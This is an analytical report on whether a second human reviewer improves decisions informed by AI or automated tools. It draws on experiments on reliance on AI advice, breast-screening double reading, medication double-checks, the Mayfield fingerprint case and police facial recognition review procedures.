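In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's answer. The rest also saw the answer of an earlier worker who had judged the review without AI. These second opinions agreed with the AI on about 77, 51 or 30 percent of reviews, depending on the condition.

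In all three conditions, the second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Even when it usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The AI was right three times out of four, so the second opinion added about 3 points to overall accuracy in cases where the AI was wrong and took away about 4.5 in cases where it was right. The overall change in accuracy was not significant in any condition. With effects of this size, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time.

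Participants seem to have become generally warier of the AI without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants used the frequency of disagreement as a rough guide to the AI's quality instead of examining each case.

The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the stated source of a second opinion mattered. Some participants were told it came from another worker and others that it came from another AI, though workers had written all the opinions. The stated source made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four conditions with a second opinion, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them. The second opinions came from strangers, and a colleague's view may carry more weight in an office where people know each other.

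In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, everyone outside the control group could click a button to request a second opinion. Overall, having this option increased under-reliance and did not significantly reduce over-reliance. But only about a third of the people who had the button used it.

Lu and colleagues therefore compared people who requested opinions with similar people who did not have that option. Among the 31 who requested opinions that usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47 percent, compared with 61 percent in the matched group, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. Accuracy was 73 percent compared with 69 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 44 who requested opinions that usually disagreed with the AI, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose again.

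The result for the 31 is encouraging but tentative. The researchers matched people on characteristics such as age and education, but people who ask for another opinion may simply be more careful. They also asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong, requesting an opinion on 51 percent of the reviews it got wrong and 47 percent of those it got right. If Hughes could decide when to consult Amin, he probably wouldn't ask her about a flag he had no doubts about, even though that is when he most needs her.

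These participants also may not have behaved like careful reviewers. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Few can have read the reviews in full, so participants may have used the second opinion instead of reading. They were also free to ignore the second opinion, whereas Hughes can't stop Lang's payments if Amin says no.

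### When the advisers all agree

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 participants advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They answered on their own first, then saw the advice and made a final decision. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time.

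Three AIs led to better decisions than one on the income and dating tasks, but only by about 3 or 4 percentage points. They did not significantly improve decisions on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Whether the AIs agreed made a much larger difference. In the reoffending task with three AIs, some participants gave the right answer first but then saw most of the AIs disagree. They kept their answer 75 percent of the time if one AI supported it, but only 42 percent if none did. With five AIs, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer 67 percent of the time if all five AIs agreed and 38 percent if one gave a different answer.

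Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often. But the panel's agreement also made people less likely to defend a correct answer. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or how much people relied on them.

This matters for the order in which Lang's office does its checks. If Hughes rejects a flag, the case may never reach Amin. She then sees only files on which he and the software agree. If she can also see his verdict, she always gets the same advice from both and never sees a disagreement that would remind her that either can be wrong.

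The film-review experiments are somewhat more reassuring on this point. People who saw a second opinion that agreed with the AI did not accept the AI's answer more often than people who saw no second opinion. However, they may have stayed sceptical because they also saw second opinions that disagreed with the AI on other reviews, an experience Amin wouldn't have.

### A second person who breaks ties

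In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a two-person procedure that includes judgements by doctors. One person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

The researchers simulated these pairs by combining more than 41,000 judgements that 1,229 people had made individually in earlier studies. The ten datasets included dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies, and people predicting whether defendants would be arrested again.

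The procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate. People who received AI advice kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when the advice wrongly contradicted it. In the simulated procedure, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47 percent of such disagreements.

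The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of cases. When people received the AI's advice directly, they changed their minds in only 34 percent of such cases.

This could be a bad trade-off for a decision that takes something away from a person, because the procedure is effectively a majority vote in which the software has one of three votes. If Hughes rejected the flag on Lang's case, Amin and the software could outvote him, and Lang would lose her support. Under the rule that both reviewers must confirm a flag, his rejection would be enough to protect her.

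In the procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, a wrong output that the first person accepts takes effect without another check. Amin's job is to check the outputs that Hughes accepts, so the 47 percent figure doesn't measure how many of Hughes's mistakes she would catch.

The second person hadn't seen the AI's answer and still often made the same mistake, which supports the earlier point that hiding the answer may not make people independent of it.

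People also make some of the same mistakes as each other. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, combined individual judgements into simulated committees that decided by majority vote. Without AI assistance, individuals were right 67.8 percent of the time and committees 70.5 percent. If the individuals' errors had been independent, the committees would have reached 75.6 percent, so they achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

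### Would professionals do better?

Expertise seems to help, but not enough to make a single reviewer reliable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation, tutors went wrong on 66 percent of the questions the AI got wrong, and online workers on 75.5 percent. When the only explanation was the AI's reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

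Knowing that a decision is important may not help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment with 52 people, participants relied on wrong AI advice more when the stakes were higher. The sample was small and the stakes were part of an experiment, so this doesn't show that officials get more careless as decisions get more serious. But an office shouldn't assume that its staff will question the software because a decision could cut off someone's housing support.

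Participants in both studies worked alone, so the results can help to estimate how often Hughes would accept a wrong flag, but not how often Amin would then accept it too.

### What carries over to two officials with a veto

The trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance almost certainly applies here too. The both-must-confirm rule should reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, as in Keller and Osman's model, unless social loafing cancels the benefit. The size of both changes would depend on how often Amin disagreed with Hughes, and on which files.

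This trade-off is easier to accept for a fraud flag than for a film review, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An office could reasonably choose dual review for decisions like Lang's even if overall accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

Groups that had to agree over-relied on AI more, but this is less likely to happen with the two officials as long as each can reject a flag without persuading the other. It could happen if Hughes and Amin had to discuss every disagreement until they agreed, or if the office used the software's score to break ties, as some chatroom groups did with the AI's advice.

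To test this directly, researchers would give trained officials the same realistic files, some with wrong AI outputs. They would randomly assign the files to one reviewer, to two reviewers who could see each other's verdicts, or to two who couldn't. Another group of single reviewers should get twice as much time per file, to separate the effect of a second person from that of extra time. The researchers should report how many wrong outputs and how many correct ones each arrangement rejected.

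## What has double checking achieved in medicine and forensic work?

In breast screening, a second reader finds roughly one more cancer for every eight to ten that the first finds. There is little good evidence that double-checking medicines in hospitals prevents errors, perhaps because nurses rarely check independently of each other. In a 2011 test, no two fingerprint examiners working separately made the same false identification. But in a real case in 2004, four examiners all identified the wrong man, even though they could have corrected each other.

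### Two readers for one mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two specialists, called readers, examine every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). Each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists read each screening without knowing the other's decision, and the programme recalled a woman if either wanted to. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

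The second readers therefore caused about six false alarms for each extra cancer they found, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first readers. Some of the extra cancers may also have been less dangerous. Of the extra invasive cancers, 59 percent were of the lowest grade, compared with 40 percent of the invasive cancers the first readers found, and some low-grade cancers would never have made the woman ill.

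England uses a different rule, called arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group decides if the readers disagree. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, report results for 1,119,191 women. The table compares the first reader's decisions with the final results in each country.

| Per 1,000 women | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
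| Netherlands, first reader | 6.2 | 23.4 |
| Netherlands, either reader can recall | 7.0 | 28.7 |
| England, first reader | 7.8 | 44.7 |
| England, two readers with arbitration | 8.6 | 32.3 |

Double reading found about 0.8 more cancers per 1,000 women in both countries, but false alarms rose in the Netherlands and fell in England. This matches the earlier calculation for Keller and Osman, in which a third reviewer reduced both kinds of error. The English figures slightly overstate the benefit, because a cancer that the first reader suspected but arbitrators wrongly dismissed isn't counted among those the first reader found. English readers also initially recalled many more women, so arbitrators had more false alarms to remove.

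The Dutch data give a rough idea of how often two readers miss the same cancers. By the end of the two-year follow-up, 866 cancers had been found, of which the first readers had missed 250. If the second readers had been equally good and their mistakes independent, they would have caught about 178 of those 250, but they caught only 82. In the model used for Keller and Osman, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two readers' mistakes, even though neither could see the other's decision. The true correlation is probably lower, because some of these cancers weren't yet visible on the mammogram, so no reader could have found them.

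The benefit also depends on who the second reader is. In an older Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists worked in changing pairs and discussed their disagreements. Double reading found 37 more cancers and raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9 to 68.6 percent. The two breast specialists among the eight found 25 of the 37. Discussion also led one pair to dismiss a cancer that the first reader had correctly suspected.

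### Hiding the first reader's decision

Some English screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, while others hide it, with the software showing only the word "Entered". Cooper and colleagues used this difference to test whether second readers copy first readers.

Among women attending their first screening, second readers were slightly more likely to agree with the first reader's decision to recall a woman if they could see it. They agreed 74.7 percent of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8 percent when it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, visibility made no difference.

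In England, a second reader who copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman does harm, because a third person arbitrates only when the two readers disagree. Centres that hid the first reader's decision from the second recalled slightly fewer women, and 22.1 percent of those they recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent elsewhere. They did not find significantly more cancers.

Blinding may not explain all of these differences. First readers at the centres that hid decisions also recalled fewer women, even though first readers have no earlier decision to copy. Those centres may have had more experienced staff.

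Cooper and colleagues describe only one earlier study that directly compared blinded and unblinded second reading in a screening programme. In that study, Klompenhouwer and colleagues found that Dutch readers detected 83 percent of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision and 76 percent when they could, but blinding also led to more false alarms. One reader's decision to recall was enough in the Netherlands, so copying it didn't change the outcome. Blinding probably improved detection by stopping second readers from deferring to an all-clear, a kind of deference that the English data don't show. Both studies therefore indicate that seeing a colleague's decision can influence a reader, but they differ on which decisions have this effect.

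The English result about recalls fits Amin's case better, because she sees only the flags that Hughes has confirmed. If she behaved like those radiologists, she would reject about 30 of every 100 flags without seeing his verdict, and about 25 when she could see it. Hiding his verdict would make her usefully more independent, though by less than the laboratory studies of blinding might suggest.

### When the AI suggestion is wrong

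*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in the journal *Radiology*, reports the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but some of the other 40 were wrong.

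Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that moderately experienced radiologists chose the right category only 24.8 percent of the time when the AI suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 45.5 percent of the time, more than 36 percentage points below their result with correct suggestions.

The scale has several steps, and an error of one step may not change what happens to the patient, so a wrong category isn't always a missed cancer. The experiment had no second reader, but if two very experienced radiologists had seen the same wrong suggestions and made independent mistakes, both would have chosen a wrong category about 30 percent of the time. If their errors were correlated, that figure would be higher.

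### Letting AI decide who gets a second reader

Researchers have tested whether software can replace the second reader. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reviews older software that marks suspicious areas. It includes a 2008 study of 28,204 women by Gilbert and colleagues, in which one reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers without it found 7.06. The single reader recalled 3.9 percent of women, compared with 3.4 percent for the two readers.

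Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either standard double reading of their mammograms or a newer arrangement that used AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading. That is about 82 women compared with 93. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening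 was not appreciably worse than standard reading, and it did. It was too small to establish that AI-supported screening led to fewer interval cancers.

Other results favoured the AI arrangement more clearly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert paper, reports that the arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 percent. The arrangement detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women.

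This is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop the second reader for most women if it uses AI in this way. But it doesn't show that a machine can replace human review, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. The medical reference service epocrates describes the arrangement as "AI-enabled single reading", which leaves out the women with the highest scores, who still had two readers. The 44 percent saving implies that this group was roughly one woman in eight.

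The trial also changed both the number of readers and the information they had at once. No group had two readers who both used the AI, and none had a single reader without it. The AI's marks on the images may therefore have contributed more to finding the extra cancers than how it assigned second readers.

The results of MASAI and the experiment with 27 radiologists seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. In the experiment, Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happens when a suggestion is wrong. MASAI counted the results over all cases, most of which the AI presumably scored sensibly. A system can improve a programme as a whole and still mislead radiologists about particular women, who benefit little from the better average.

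A woman whose cancer gets a low score also has only one reader to find it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past Norwegian mammograms, found that the software version used in MASAI gave 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but only 45 percent of the interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had one reader, though many of those cancers may have been invisible to anyone at the time. A newer version gave 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, so a routine update can change who gets a second reader.

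Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, added AI without removing either radiologist. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had seen nothing wrong. This found more cancers than conventional double reading. It saves no radiologists' time on the first two readings, but it keeps their judgements separate from the AI's.

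### Nurses checking medicines

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The 2026 review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse's words or actions influence the second.

Suppose a doctor orders 120 milligrams of a drug, and the bottle contains 40 milligrams per millilitre, so the right amount is 3 millilitres. A nurse who is used to a weaker version, with 20 milligrams per millilitre, draws up 6. She shows a colleague the syringe and asks, "Six millilitres, okay?" The colleague sees that the syringe contains 6 millilitres and agrees. He has checked that she measured accurately, but not that she calculated correctly. In an independent check, he would work out the amount from the order and the bottle before she told him hers.

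The review cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues, who found that nurses carried out more than 90 percent of required double checks. Only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. Most were primed, and those did not significantly reduce medication errors.

A hospital that looked only at its records would have concluded that staff nearly always followed the double-checking rule. The logs that the AI Act requires for face matches have the same weakness.

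These observations are evidence against primed checks. They provide very little evidence about independent checks, because only about ten in every thousand checks were independent, which was too few to judge. Earlier research has the same gap. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies in that review had not defined independent checking or measured whether nurses did it.

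The intensive care study itself is more favourable. It looked at doses that patients should have received but didn't. Nurses had double-checked 260 prescriptions, 11 of which had omitted doses, and the researchers calculate that double-checking reduced the risk of an omission by 30 percent. The comparison was not randomised, so nurses who double-checked may also have been more careful in other ways. But a missing dose may be easier for a second person to catch than a wrong one, because they only have to notice that the patient hasn't had it.

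### The wrong man in the Madrid bombing case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators with a fingerprint on it and sent an image of the print to other countries, including the United States. The FBI identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and arrested him on 6 May. He spent 14 days in custody. The print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

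The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, which investigates misconduct and mistakes within the department, published a review of the case in 2006. The review shows what the examiners knew when they compared the prints.

| Examiner | What he knew |
|---|---|
| Terry Green, first FBI examiner | The print came from the Madrid investigation, and a computer had ranked Mayfield's print fourth on a list of 20 candidates. He did not know whose print it was. |
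| John Massey, official verifier | An FBI colleague had already declared a match. |
| Michael Wieners, head of the unit | Green and Massey had both declared a match, and Green had an explanation for the differences. |
| Kenneth Moses, expert appointed by the court | The FBI had declared a match. |

All four agreed that it was Mayfield's print. The first three had the usual safeguards of experience and seniority. Wieners chose Massey to verify the comparison because Massey had 35 years of practice. But Wieners had told Green that the comparison looked good before he asked Massey.

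The computer search made the task unusually hard. The FBI's system searched the prints of more than 47 million people for those most similar to the print from the bag. Daoud's prints weren't in it, so at best it could find someone with a similar print. Ten of the 15 points that Green matched to Mayfield also fitted Daoud. This is the lookalike problem from the earlier model, and it arises with police facial recognition too. A fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated errors told the Inspector General that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications, and that all but one began with a computer search.

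After seeing Mayfield's print, Green reasoned backwards from it and found five more details in the blurry print from the bag that Daoud's finger doesn't have. The examiners also explained away a whole section in the upper left that didn't match by supposing another finger had touched the bag there. Wieners said this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted the explanation.

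Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to complete in the time he had. The other had concerns about the upper left section but mentioned them only in passing, if at all. Neither had a formal role, so their doubts did not stop the identification.

The best chance to correct the mistake came on 13 April, when the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later the FBI replied that it was "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish disagreed or asking an uninvolved examiner to start again. Since first identifying Mayfield, its examiners had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. Wieners admitted that if the person identified had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising, the laboratory might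 have been more sceptical.

Experts disagree about how much the lack of blinding contributed to the error. A panel of fingerprint specialists convened by the FBI concluded that knowledge of Green's answer had "tainted" the later examinations. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence that this knowledge had kept Massey from disagreeing, partly because Massey refused to be interviewed and had not been required to write down his reasons. According to the review, Moses made the same mistake even though he was under no pressure to support a colleague.

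That is a reasonable argument against office loyalty as the cause of the mistake, but a weaker one against expectation. Moses worked outside the FBI but knew its conclusion. He later described noticing eight matching details, at which point "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He might have made the same mistake without knowing the FBI's view, since the prints were very similar, but his agreement can't show what a blinded examiner would have concluded.

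### Examiners who worked separately

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested fingerprint examiners on pairs of prints that the researchers already knew to be matches or non-matches. Five examiners made six false identifications between them, a rate of 0.1 percent. Examiners wrongly excluded true matches far more often, at a rate of 7.5 percent, and 85 percent of examiners made this error at least once.

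Several examiners had judged the same pairs independently, and no two had made the same false identification. A second, independent examination would therefore have caught all six false identifications, along with most of the missed matches.

This is the best result for double checking in any of the three fields, but it is based on only six mistakes. The second examination was also hypothetical, as in the simulated pairs studied by Berger and colleagues. The examiners weren't working on a terrorist attack, and nobody told them that a respected colleague had already found a match.

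A test by the Miami-Dade police had a similar result. According to the National Institute of Justice's *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?*, after an independent reviewer verified the decisions, there were no false identifications and examiners missed 3 percent of true matches.

In a later retest, fingerprint examiners repeated none of their four earlier false identifications but 30 percent of their missed matches. This suggests that many false identifications are lapses that a second look can correct, even when the same person takes it. The Mayfield error was harder to correct because the prints did look alike, and each new examiner learned the wrong answer before examining them.

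Massey, Moses and the second nurse in the syringe example started from someone else's conclusion, whereas the examiners in the 2011 test and the Dutch radiologists started from the evidence. Disagreement must also have some effect. In England, a disagreement sends the mammogram to arbitration, while the FBI treated the Spanish result as something to rebut.

### When nobody learns the right answer

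Breast screening programmes can measure the benefit of a second reader because they eventually learn who had cancer. Biopsies show which recalls were right, and cancers diagnosed between screenings reveal at least some that both readers missed. Few public authorities that decide on people's rights have a comparable way to find out whether their decisions were right.

Petra Lang's case is closest to the medication check. Her payslip shows that the payment was for arrears, just as the bottle shows the strength of the drug, and if the wording is unclear, the office can ask her former employer. The office could therefore take a sample of confirmed flags, establish the facts and count how many mistakes Amin had caught.

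A face match is more like a fingerprint match in that there is a right answer, but in real cases the authorities may never learn it. The FBI discovered its mistake only because Spanish police searched the ruins of an apartment where suspects had blown themselves up, found documents with Daoud's name and had his prints on file from an immigration matter. The Inspector General calls it "good fortune" that both men's prints came to the FBI's attention. Otherwise, the record would have shown an identification made by an experienced examiner and confirmed by three others.

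When police detain a suspect because of a score that predicts reoffending, there is no right answer to discover later. If two officers confirmed the score, their agreement is the only sign that they were right, and the Mayfield case shows that examiners can agree and still be wrong.

A false alarm also has different consequences. About four out of five women whom the Dutch and English programmes recalled did not have cancer. That is tolerable because a recall leads to more tests, and treatment begins only after a biopsy. If a benefits office stopped payments with the same accuracy, four out of five people it cut off would lose their payments wrongly. A recall is more like opening an investigation into Lang than stopping her support.

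For the same reason, the office couldn't copy MASAI and give a second reviewer to the cases with the highest scores. A high score in screening means that cancer is likely, and the extra reader helps to find it, whereas a high score in Lang's office means that the software rates fraud as very likely, not that the software is likely to be wrong. A second reviewer there would be most useful for the kinds of flag that have often been wrong, such as those based on a single large payment.

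People accused of something can also supply evidence that isn't in the file. Lang can explain where the money came from, whereas a woman usually can't tell a radiologist whether a shadow on her mammogram is a tumour. Mayfield told the court that the fingerprint wasn't his and that he didn't know how it had got onto the bag. He was right, but shortly before his release the court's own expert still endorsed the FBI's mistaken match.

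## What has happened when two people checked police facial recognition matches?

The public doesn't know how often a second examiner has stopped a wrong facial recognition match, because police mostly publish the number of searches and matches, not mistakes. The Dutch police have detailed rules for keeping examiners' judgements separate, while Detroit's rules don't stop the second examiner from seeing the first one's decision. In two well-known wrongful arrests in Detroit, it is unclear whether a second examiner checked the match. Both times, police then used a photo line-up that was likely to repeat the software's mistake.

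### How a search finds lookalikes

A search starts with a "probe image", such as a still from a shop's security camera. The World Economic Forum's *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022), written with INTERPOL, a United Nations research institute and the Dutch police, describes the usual steps. An examiner decides whether the image is good enough to use. The software turns the face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with the templates in a reference database, which often consists of mugshots. It returns a list of the most similar faces, and the examiner picks a possible match or rejects them all.

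The FBI's facial recognition system returns a list of 2 to 50 people, with a default of 20, according to an FBI official's testimony to Congress, *Statement of Kimberly J. Del Greco* (Del Greco, 2019). At least 19 of the people on a list of 20 are wrong matches, and all 20 are if the offender has no photograph in the database. A settlement attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) now requires Detroit police to warn detectives about this in every report of a possible match.

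A large database makes a convincing wrong candidate more likely. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the man on camera to fool a careful examiner. A database of 10,000 people probably contains no such stranger, but one of 3 million contains about 30, and the software is designed to find them. Three million is a realistic size. Fraunhofer IGD's *Evaluation of biometric systems for identifying individuals* describes a test with images from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), in which four systems searched about 4.8 million portraits of some 3 million people and listed 100 candidates per search.

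Better software only partly solves this. Del Greco reported that the FBI's new algorithm had a "rank 1" accuracy of 99.12 percent. Such figures normally measure how often the right person ranks first when that person is in the database. If the offender isn't in the database, a better algorithm may return an innocent person who looks even more like the offender.

This is also why two examiners tend to make the same mistakes. A search of millions of faces removes most of the wrong matches that would be easy to spot, leaving mainly lookalikes like those in the earlier calculation. The first examiner then picks the most convincing face, so the second must make the hardest comparison using the same blurry probe image.

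### How often people accept the wrong face

Most people are worse at comparing unfamiliar faces than they expect. Biometric Update's *Hire the right people to be in the facial recognition loop* reports on research by the psychologist David White and others at the University of New South Wales. Passport officers were wrong about 20 percent of the time when they decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and university students were wrong about as often. When the researchers took possible impostors from a gallery of very similar faces, the error rate rose to about 50 percent.

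If two officers each accepted half of such lookalikes and their errors were independent, they would both accept the same 25 out of 100. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would both accept about 38. A single examiner who accepted only 20 would do better than either pair. A police force that can test its staff might gain more from choosing a good first examiner than from adding a mediocre second one.

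The passport officers' results don't show how well specialist police examiners do. The Dutch police test applicants' natural ability to compare images and hire only those who do well, and new examiners then train under supervision. The World Economic Forum's framework also recommends using face comparison tests in recruitment. Testing applicants makes sense because students and passport officers scored equally, which suggests that years in the job don't necessarily make someone good at comparing faces.

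Checking a match is difficult partly because one person's face can look different in two photographs. The same Biometric Update report gives an example in which different cameras took two pictures minutes apart in similar light, and the face looked slightly wider in one. An examiner therefore can't reject every candidate whose face seems a little too wide. But excusing some differences makes it easier to excuse one that matters, as the FBI's fingerprint examiners did in the Mayfield case.

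### Who checks the match, and what they know

| Police body | Who checks after the first examiner? | Can they see earlier judgements? | What if they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch police | Two other experts | They work independently, but know that someone suspects a match | The most cautious conclusion normally stands |
| INTERPOL | A second examiner | Not specified | INTERPOL shares a match only if both agree |
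| Detroit police | A second examiner, then a supervisor | Nothing in the rules prevents it | A match needs all three signatures |
| FBI, as described in 2019 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The Dutch rules are the most thorough of these. *Vakbijlage Gelaatsvergelijking* (2024), a technical guide by the Dutch police, explains that the first expert sees only the candidates' faces and reference numbers, not their names, birth dates or arrest records. This way, a candidate's criminal record can't make his face seem more familiar. If the first expert finds no match, a second expert repeats the whole search without using the first expert's work.

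If the first expert finds a possible match, two others compare the faces, and the person who ran the search can't be one of them. They work independently, each filling in a form to record whether each feature, such as the nose or an ear, corresponds, differs, can't be seen, or is highly distinctive. They can also record an "explicable difference", for example if they think the camera angle has made the jaw look different. Each then writes and explains a conclusion.

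The guide specifies how to combine the two experts' conclusions. If one sees "indications" that the faces belong to the same person and the other sees "many indications", the police report the weaker conclusion. If one sees indications of a match and the other sees many indications that these are different people, the result is inconclusive. When the experts are further apart, a manager checks whether someone broke the procedure. If so, two new experts redo the comparison; otherwise, the most cautious conclusion stands.

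This is stricter than Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which doesn't clearly require the two reviewers to be unaware of each other's answers. The Dutch government also told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that investigators may receive the photograph and identity of a possible match from the police's separate database of foreigners if the experts' combined conclusion is that the faces are similar. Withholding the name until then prevents detectives from acting on it too early.

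The procedure still has weaknesses. The two experts don't know each other's conclusions, but they know they are given a pair of photographs because someone thought the faces might match. That person may be the expert who ran the search, a colleague or a member of the public with a tip. The final report contains only the joint conclusion, so a detective who reads that the comparison was inconclusive may not learn that one expert saw many signs that it was the wrong man.

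In 2024 the Dutch police received 2,022 images for comparison, according to Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*. Only 884 were good enough to search, and 499 of those (56 percent) led to a match. Two years earlier, before the police introduced a new algorithm, the rate was 20 percent. The new algorithm may have found more offenders, or lookalikes that more experts accepted. The number of matches doesn't show which happened, but knowing how many candidates the two later experts rejected would help.

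INTERPOL, which helps police in 195 member countries work together, has a simpler rule. INTERPOL's *Facial Recognition* explains that its officers examine every candidate list and report a potential candidate, no candidate or an inconclusive result. The World Economic Forum's framework adds that a second examiner reviews a possible match, and that INTERPOL shares it only if both agree. This applies even when a border guard is waiting for an answer about a traveller.

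The framework recommends "blind verification or examination by a second expert", so a police force could follow it without hiding the first expert's answer from the second. It also accepts that, in exceptional cases, police may act without any expert check during a live search, for example to prevent an imminent terrorist attack.

In Detroit, the second analyst probably knows the first one's answer. According to Detroit Police Department (2024), a second analyst reviews the results only after the first has found a candidate. If the second analyst agrees, the match goes to a supervisor. The supervisor sees only matches that two people have already approved, much like the head of the FBI's fingerprint unit in the Mayfield case.

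The Detroit directive doesn't specify what happens if the second examiner disagrees. The first examiner must get a match confirmed by "at least one other examiner", which doesn't rule out asking a third after the second has refused. The report form has space for one peer reviewer. If a third examiner did agree, the detective might see two signatures and never learn about the refusal.

Del Greco told Congress that trained FBI specialists carried out "multiple layers of manual review", but did not say whether two of them compared the same faces. One layer may be the FBI agent who receives the result and must investigate further. GAO, the US government's audit office, had earlier reported that FBI analysts reviewed candidates by hand and sent agents at most one or two photographs. Neither description shows that the FBI used dual review, and its rules may have changed since.

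Del Greco also argued that 390,186 searches by the FBI's specialist unit had led to no findings of civil liberties violations, and that no agents had raised concerns about accuracy. This is weak evidence that the matches were right. The audit she cites examined whether staff followed privacy law and FBI policy, and an agent who drops a wrong lead may never find out why it failed.

Once they have completed training, local police forces can search the FBI's mugshots themselves and have their own staff review the candidates. The US Department of Justice recommends, but does not require, that police review the top candidates by hand before they focus on one, and that they treat a result only as a lead.

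It is unclear whether German police need a second examiner. They use the technology on a much larger scale than the Dutch. *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026) reports that criminal investigation departments ran 313,500 searches in the BKA's system in 2025, up from 121,000 the year before. (This isn't directly comparable with the Dutch figure, because police may search the same image more than once.)

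A Dutch-style check would take a lot of staff time at that scale, but it might still be feasible. If one search in ten produced a possible match and two experts each spent half an hour on it, the checks would take about 31,000 hours a year, or roughly 20 full-time jobs nationwide.

### Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. He was innocent. In March 2019, the Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which matched it with his driving licence photograph.

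Detroit had no facial recognition policy at the time of that search. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, the city's police bought their own software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without one. The first directive, Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), took effect that September, after the search but before Williams's arrest. It is unclear whether a second examiner at the state police had compared the faces, so his arrest isn't evidence that dual review failed.

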